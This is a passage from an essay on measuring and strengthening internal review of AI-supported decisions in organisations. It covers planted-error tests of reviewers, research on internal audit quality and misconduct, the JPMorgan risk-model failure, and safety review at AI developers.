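Airports use a version of this method. During normal screening, software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. Nobody has to remove anything from the bags, because the weapons are only in the images.

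Suppose the software company plants 20 errors over several months and its reviewers find 12. The detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. At the same detection rate, the interval would be 49% to 70% with 80 planted errors and 53% to 67% with 200. These intervals assume that finding one error doesn't affect the chance of finding another. If five of the eight misses in the first example happened in one careless afternoon, the true uncertainty is wider.

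Small programmes of planted errors can reveal a serious problem but not a modest change. An organisation would need about 700 planted errors before the change and another 700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 37% to 30%, the size of the drop that Wiles and colleagues found. A cooperative that plants 20 errors a year can't tell from them whether a new form has helped a little.

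The rate can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors reviewers missed. If they found nine real errors in the same period at a detection rate of 60%, there were probably about 15, so they missed about six. The ends of the interval give a total of 12 to 23 real errors. This method works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones.

An organisation can also estimate how many errors reviewers miss, without planting any, by having two people check the same memos separately. Suppose the first finds ten errors, the second finds eight, and four of these are the same. The second reviewer has found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If her eight are also 40% of the total, there are 20 errors. The two have found 14 between them, which leaves six. The real number left is probably higher, because people tend to miss the same hard errors.

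### Rare errors and realistic ones

People looking for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Every document in the Wiles experiment contained errors, and anyone who has found three in the first document will look for more in the second. In a real workload where 4% of decisions contain a serious error, a reviewer may see none for weeks. She is therefore likely to catch a smaller share of errors at work than in a test session full of them.

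Planting errors in a small share of ordinary reviews gives a more realistic catch rate but takes longer. The software company reviews 77 decisions a month, so if it plants one error in every twentieth review, it will have about 46 results after a year. The cooperative traces only about 24 decisions a year and would get roughly one result a year at the same frequency. It would do better to hold an occasional practice session with old memos and treat the resulting rate as optimistic.

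Planted errors should be based on real ones, ideally taken from the log of errors that reviewers or customers have found, with names and numbers changed. An invented book title is easy to plant, so a careless tester may use nothing else. The test should also cover the other kinds of unsupported conclusion, in roughly the proportions that the organisation sees in its own drafts. A missing fact is the hardest error to plant, because the tester has to delete the fact from the memo but leave it somewhere the reviewer could reasonably find it.

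The organisation should report how many errors of each kind the reviewers caught. Reviewers who caught 12 out of 20 errors could have found all eight invented sources but only four of the 12 other errors. A citation checker could then take over checking sources, which the reviewers already do well, and they could spend the time on the other errors.

Some test memos should contain no planted errors, so that the tester can also count false alarms. The tester and a colleague verify the claims in these memos before using them. If a reviewer flags a real error that both of them missed, the flag counts as a correct catch.

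### Consent and removal

Reviewers should agree to a programme of planted errors before it starts, but not to each test, because a warning would defeat the purpose. They should know roughly how often tests happen, who sees the results and how the organisation will use them. One reviewer's score is a poor basis for judging her, because if she found three errors out of five, her true detection rate could be anywhere between about 23% and 88%. Her results should go to her first, and colleagues should see only combined results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends safe ways to report near misses with AI, and treating responsibility as shared and as a way to diagnose problems, not only to punish. The same approach suits planted errors, because reviewers who fear the results will flag everything.

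Each decision owner also needs to consent to a test that uses a planted mistake, because colleagues may otherwise think the owner made it. The owner must not tell the reviewer about the test.

Unlike a picture of a weapon in an X-ray image, a false number in a memo can spread. Somebody may copy it into a budget or act on it before the test ends. A safe procedure keeps the altered text away from the decision:

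1. A member who is neither the owner nor the reviewer makes a separate review copy and plants the error only in that copy.
2. The same member records the original wording, the altered wording and the date in a register that the reviewer can't open.
3. The owner keeps the original and does not act until the test is over.
4. As soon as the reviewer submits her findings, the member tells her about the planted error, whether or not she found it.
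5. The member deletes the review copy, checks the reviewer's notes and any revised memo for the altered wording, and asks her whether she passed anything on.
6. The owner receives the reviewer's findings about the real memo, and only then decides.

The fifth step should include any folder that an AI system can read. If the altered copy stays there, the system may use the false number in its next analysis, and no register will show that the number was a test.

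The organisation should test reviewers on an old memo instead of a live decision when a delay could harm someone, a mistake could affect a person's safety, job or pay, or an offer is about to expire. The member who runs the tests also needs a deputy with access to the register, because a planted error could otherwise go unnoticed if that member falls ill.

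## What the record of internal assurance functions shows

Planted errors test whether a reviewer finds mistakes, but not whether anyone acts on her findings or whether the organisation benefits. Listed companies, banks and AI developers have had various kinds of internal reviewers for years. Their record contains evidence for three claims: that an organisation has a reviewer, that her work changes decisions, and that those changes improve the decisions. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

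### Existence, influence and results

A job title, a written policy or a count of completed reviews can prove that a reviewer exists, but not that the reviews have any effect. Suppose a technology company announces that an internal team reviewed 300 sensitive uses of AI last year. Readers still don't know how many uses the team changed or stopped, how many projects never reached it, or how many of the 300 would have been harmless without review. The American agencies that filled in every compliance field for their high-impact AI uses proved little more than that they had reviewers.

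Showing that a review influenced a decision requires a record of the decision from before and after the review. GiveWell's estimate that red-teaming redirected tens of millions of dollars in grants is evidence of influence, although it depends on GiveWell's own judgement of what it would otherwise have funded. The cooperative could get a firmer baseline by asking each decision owner to write down her intended decision before the review begins. If she plans to sign a three-year contract and then signs a one-month trial instead, the log will contain both, and nobody will have to reconstruct her intentions a year later. She might still have changed her mind without the review.

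To show that results improved, somebody has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the reviewer. This is much harder.

### Why better results are hard to prove

Careful organisations are more likely to have good reviewers, but they would probably have fewer disasters than careless ones even without them. Suppose half of 1,000 companies are careful and half are careless. Each year 1% of the careful ones and 3% of the careless ones have an accounting scandal, and internal auditors make no difference. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones employ good auditors, there will be 7 scandals a year among the 500 companies with good auditors and 13 among the other 500. A researcher who compared the two groups would find 46% fewer scandals where the auditors were good. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as the independence of the board,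 but no database records how careful a company is.

An organisation that compares its own results before and after it appoints a reviewer avoids this problem, but it has too few errors for a reliable comparison. The software company traces 120 top-tier decisions a year. At the rates assumed earlier, 4% contain a serious error and a six-hour trace finds 60% of those errors, so on average 4.8 serious errors a year would get through without review and 1.9 with it. Despite this large improvement, there is about an 18% chance that at least as many errors would get through in the first year with review as in the year before. The calculation also relies on every error eventually coming to light. When a reviewer prevents an error, her note is the only record of it, and the decision's owner may sincerely believe that she would have spotted the error herself.

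The comparison would be fairer if the software company reviewed a random half of its middle-tier decisions and compared their outcomes with those of the other half. But a one-hour review finds only 30% of serious errors, so the company would need about 3,600 decisions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 600 middle-tier decisions a year, that would take twelve years. Several organisations could pool their results if they agreed on what counts as a serious error.

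Companies also distort the record by choosing what to publish. A company has more reason to describe a review that went well than one that its executives ignored. Outsiders learn of failures that become too large or too public to hide, such as the consultancies' invented citations. Ordinary successes and small failures mostly go unpublished.

### Internal auditors and the accounts

Much of the research on outcomes concerns the accounts of listed companies, which are public and follow common rules. Researchers look for signs of earnings management, which means using the discretion that accounting rules allow, or exceeding it, to make profits look better or steadier than they are.

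One sign that a company may be adjusting its accounts is an unusual level of accruals. An accrual is an entry that affects profit before or after the cash moves, such as a €1 million sale recorded when the goods are delivered but before the customer pays. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a normal level of accruals from figures such as sales and equipment, and treat the remainder as abnormal. Another sign is a profit that exactly meets or barely beats stock market analysts' forecasts. A company can do this honestly, but one that does it repeatedly may be adjusting its accounts to reach the forecast.

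Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, tested whether companies with better internal auditors showed fewer of these signs. They scored each audit team on six components from the standard that external auditors use to decide how far to trust a company's internal auditors. Companies whose teams scored higher showed less earnings management by both measures.

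More recent evidence from Britain is consistent with this. *Internal audit quality and earnings management* (Ismael and Kamel, 2021) matched postal questionnaires from 115 heads of internal audit at listed companies outside the financial sector with the companies' accounts. Companies with higher internal audit quality had lower abnormal accruals. The heads of audit were describing their own departments, so some may have overstated their quality, but it isn't obvious why those at companies with lower abnormal accruals would overstate it more.

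Abnormal accruals are also an uncertain measure of bad conduct. They are the part of a company's accruals that a statistical model doesn't predict, and a company that has just bought a competitor or changed its business may look abnormal for innocent reasons. Regulators' allegations against executives are rarer but easier to interpret.

### Internal auditors and misconduct

*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) is a doctoral dissertation, a version of which appeared in a journal in 2015. It covers 617 American companies from 2000 to 2009, or 1,398 company-years. The Institute of Internal Auditors supplied confidential survey data on the audit teams' experience, professional certificates, training, size and reporting relationship with the board's audit committee, and on whether the company used internal audit as a training ground for managers. Ege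 measured misconduct by credible allegations that executives had intentionally broken the law, for example through fraud or bribery. The allegations came from government enforcement actions and from shareholder lawsuits that ended in a settlement.

Companies with better internal audit had less misconduct. With other factors held at their averages, a rise of one standard deviation in audit quality, roughly the difference between an average team and one better than five in six others, was associated with a fall in the yearly chance of misconduct of 0.5 percentage points from a base rate of 1.6%, or 29.7% in relative terms. If a case of misconduct cost a company $100 million, that reduction would be worth about $500,000 a year, provided that better auditing caused it.

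The link remained after Ege adjusted for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor, and also after an adjustment for serious weaknesses companies had disclosed in their financial controls. It appeared in both earlier and later parts of the decade, so the American reforms that followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals can't explain it. The link was weaker for misconduct unrelated to the accounts. Overall audit quality still mattered there, but no component, including competence, was significant on its own.

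These adjustments don't remove every other explanation. The invented companies above showed a gap of 46% with auditors who did nothing, so a gap of 30% could also come partly from unmeasured carefulness. Executives who intend to cheat may prefer weak auditors and underfund them, in which case poor auditing is a result of misconduct as much as a cause. The data also contain only discovered misconduct, so if good auditors help to expose wrongdoing, their companies would look worse than they are.

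Ege tried to deal with this by following the companies after the misconduct became public. During the years of misconduct, their internal auditors had been less competent than those at a matched group of companies. Afterwards they improved relative to that group, mainly because the companies hired auditors with more experience and more certificates. This spending suggests that boards thought internal audit was useful, but companies in disgrace also want to be seen to act, and sometimes they have no choice. The drug company Amgen, for instance, promised to set up an internal audit programme for healthcare compliance in a settlement with a government inspector after it had illegally marketed two drugs. Companies that start from a low level also have more room to improve than their matches. The later hiring is therefore better evidence that boards and regulators believe internal audit works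 than that it does work.

Ege also found that audit quality helps to identify companies with accounting misconduct even when an investor already has a standard formula for detecting misstated accounts, based on figures such as unpaid bills and stock levels. A weak audit team is therefore a warning sign whether it permits misconduct or results from it. Members of a flat organisation could likewise treat an owner's or founder's attempts to weaken the reviewer as a warning sign.

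### Competence and independence

Ege also separated the auditors' competence from their objectivity. Competence had a clear link with less misconduct. Objectivity was lower in the companies with misconduct when Ege compared the groups directly, but it had no clear link once the other factors were included. Of the separate components, only professional certification had a consistent link of its own.

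Objectivity is hard to measure from outside, so this may not mean that the cooperative can stop worrying about its reviewer's ties to colleagues and consider only whether she can read a contract. The formal reporting line may have little to do with who actually has power over the auditors. Ege quotes a director who said that his company's head of internal audit "technically" reported to the chair of the audit committee but added, "In reality, he reports to the CEO". A survey would probably record that company's auditors as independent.

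*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, which found that competence and independence work only together, makes a related criticism of earlier research. Studies such as the one by Prawitt and colleagues commonly recorded the audit committee's influence as yes or no, based on the formal reporting line. This measure can't distinguish a committee that reads every report from one that only meets the head of audit once a year.

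Ege tested whether competence helped more in companies where objectivity was high, and found no such pattern. But Ege warns that all the companies in the sample may already have had enough objectivity for competence to work. They were mostly large, and one of the four biggest accounting firms audited them in all but 67 of the 1,398 company-years. If every internal auditor in a study has at least moderate protection from the people under review, the study can't show what happens to reviewers with none, and a newer member of a cooperative who is reviewing its founder may well be in that position.

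The results justify spending more on skill than discussions of independence usually suggest. In 2013 the NASDAQ stock exchange proposed that every listed company have an internal audit function under the sole charge of its audit committee. Ege pointed out that the proposal dealt with objectivity and should also consider competence. A company could have complied by appointing someone who reported only to the audit committee but lacked the skill to do the job.

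### How JPMorgan approved a faulty risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invests deposits that the bank has not lent out. Newspapers called one of them the London Whale because the positions were so large. The bank had risk managers, a risk committee and a separate model review group. That group noticed a serious weakness in a faulty model but approved it before the bank relied on it.

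The model calculated value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days, for example on 19 days out of 20. The bank set limits on this figure, and in January 2012 the Chief Investment Office was over its limit. At the end of the month it started using a new model, which produced a figure about half as large, so the office was within its limit without having sold anything.

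According to the task force that the bank appointed to investigate, staff were running the new model on a series of spreadsheets and copying data between them by hand. One formula was wrong. To measure how sharply a price had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. For a move from 100 to 110, the two versions are

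correct: (110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%

in the spreadsheet: (110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every price movement looked half as large as it was, which made the portfolio seem less risky. The model also had other problems. In May the bank went back to its old model and raised the office's published average for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

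The reviewers did not find the formula, but they reported that the manual calculations were "error prone". They approved the model on the expectation that the office would automate the calculations, which it never did. In the terms used for the cooperative, the reviewers made a sound objection, the owner answered with a promise, and nobody checked whether the owner had kept it. More formal power would not obviously have helped the reviewers, because the bank already required their approval. They needed a deadline for the automation and an agreed consequence for missing it, such as a return to the old model.

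They also lacked their own evidence. The task force found that the review had concentrated on the mathematical method and on test results that the Chief Investment Office itself had submitted. Running the old and new models side by side on the same positions would have led them to ask why the measured risk had halved when the portfolio had hardly changed. They were also short of time. The office wanted the new model quickly because it was over its limit, and the task force saw some evidence that the reviewers had hurried as a result.

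The people around them could not make up for this. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions that went wrong.

The account comes from the bank, so it calls for some caution. Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led the task force, was a senior colleague of the people whose conduct was in question, and board members prepared a second report on the board itself. Fortune (2013) quotes Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who said that a company does a review this way "because you don't want to find anything unduly damaging". Fortune notes that much of the blame fell on executives who had already left and on junior staff, including an unnamed, overworked employee who pasted the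 wrong figures into a spreadsheet. An internal report is likely to be most reliable where it embarrasses the institution that wrote it, as in the admission that reviewers saw the weakness and approved the model anyway. The report's division of blame between junior staff and top executives deserves much less trust.

### Internal challenge at AI companies

AI developers have to judge technical results that few people can check, often under pressure to release a product. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at these companies covered governance, organisational controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks. The companies did hire outside specialists to test models for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers, and they held data security certificates. But neither the tests nor the certificates show whether any employee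 can delay a release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires a company to assign responsibility for assessing how well it manages the most serious risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can still choose who does the assessment and how to organise it. A signature therefore shows that somebody has the responsibility, but whether that person can change a decision depends on the company's arrangements.

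Such companies release models so quickly that internal review is difficult. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days. Even a "rapid" audit of six to eight weeks would take up 38% to 51% of that time. Auditors would have to start before the model was finished and might examine a version the company no longer planned to release. The most serious risks may also arise before release, when staff use a powerful new model inside the company, a period that outside assessments mostly omit.

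David Robinson, a senior OpenAI employee who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants the kind of rigour that people expect at nuclear power plants.

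*OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes Robinson's objection to OpenAI's trial-and-error approach, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which become larger as the systems become more capable, and pointed to a recent breach of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he also told the broadcaster NPR that the "culture is broken".

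OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can add safeguards and still give the people who assess a launch too little time to do it properly. Under the cooperative's rules, this reply would not count as an answer to an objection, because OpenAI neither cited evidence about the claim nor accepted that there was a gap.

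Robinson was well placed to see how safety reports came about, and he gave up his job before he criticised the company in public. But he is one person, and people who resign over safety are not a representative sample, since colleagues who thought their objections had been heard had no reason to write an essay about it. His complaint is good evidence that a company can have a large and visible reporting process while one of the people in charge of it thinks the company isn't careful enough. We can't infer much from it about how often OpenAI's reviewers have changed a decision.

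OpenAI changed at least one decision at about the same time. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of a model over safety concerns. An internal reviewer's objection could have caused the delay, but so could other things, such as a bad test result, a warning from outside, or an executive reading the news. To credit the review process, an outsider would need to know who raised the concern, what the company had planned to do before that, and what it changed before release. The cooperative's log would record all three.

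Reviewers who raise objections may also take personal risks, which are even harder to assess from outside. Bot Mutiny notes earlier reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. It adds that the technology news site TechCrunch, on whose article it relies, did not report any connection between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. But people who check risky work have to handle sensitive material, so almost any of them could be accused of mishandling it. Outsiders seldom have enough information to tell whether such an accusation is justified or a pretext. In the cooperative, where only the body that appointed a reviewer can remove her, requiring that body to give its reasons in writing would make this easier to judge.

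### How far the evidence carries over to flat organisations

Direct evidence would come from flat organisations that had introduced independent or tiered review of AI-supported decisions, and would compare those decisions with similar ones that nobody reviewed. The research on internal audit, the JPMorgan case and the experience of AI developers all come from organisations with executives and boards. How much of this evidence applies to a cooperative depends on which features of those organisations produced the results.

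The size of the effect on misconduct is the finding that applies least to reviews of AI-supported decisions. Executives who commit fraud know what they are doing, and may hold back if they think a competent auditor will catch them. The member who believed the AI system's figure of 11% wasn't hiding anything, so the prospect of being caught would not have stopped her, though it might have made her check the delivery charge. In her case, nearly all the benefit of a review would have to come from finding the error. A 30% reduction in the chance of fraud is therefore no basis for predicting how many unsupported conclusions a reviewer would remove.

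The finding about competence is more useful, because a person who can't recognise a faulty inference won't find one in any kind of organisation. A cooperative can't easily hire a certified auditor for four hours a week, and a certificate in accounting would not help much with a memo about shelf life. A year as deputy and tests with planted errors would suit a new reviewer better. Like the research on rotating audit staff, the finding is also a reason not to replace reviewers too quickly.

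Internal auditors at listed companies usually depend on executives for their pay and careers, and the audit committee is meant to protect their independence. A reviewer in a cooperative has the advantage that no executive can punish her, but colleagues can exclude her, and there may be no committee with the time or standing to support her. It isn't clear which arrangement leaves a reviewer freer to speak, and the studies can't settle the question because all the companies they compare have executives.

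The failure at JPMorgan depended only partly on hierarchy. Reviewers anywhere can accept test results from the people they are checking, hurry because somebody is waiting, or approve a proposal in return for a promise. Approving in return for a promise may be more tempting in a flat organisation, where it lets two colleagues avoid an argument. When an owner answers an objection by promising to do something later, the cooperative's log should record a deadline and what happens if the owner misses it. For example, if the laboratory test of the new film hasn't arrived by 1 March, the next order goes to the old supplier. The cooperative can't tell from a single case how often promises like this are broken, but the rule adds only one line to the log.

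The AI developers' problem with speed occurs wherever decisions arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, as they would at the software company if its middle tier doubled. But the company can let most of its decisions wait a week, which a developer racing competitors may feel it can't do.
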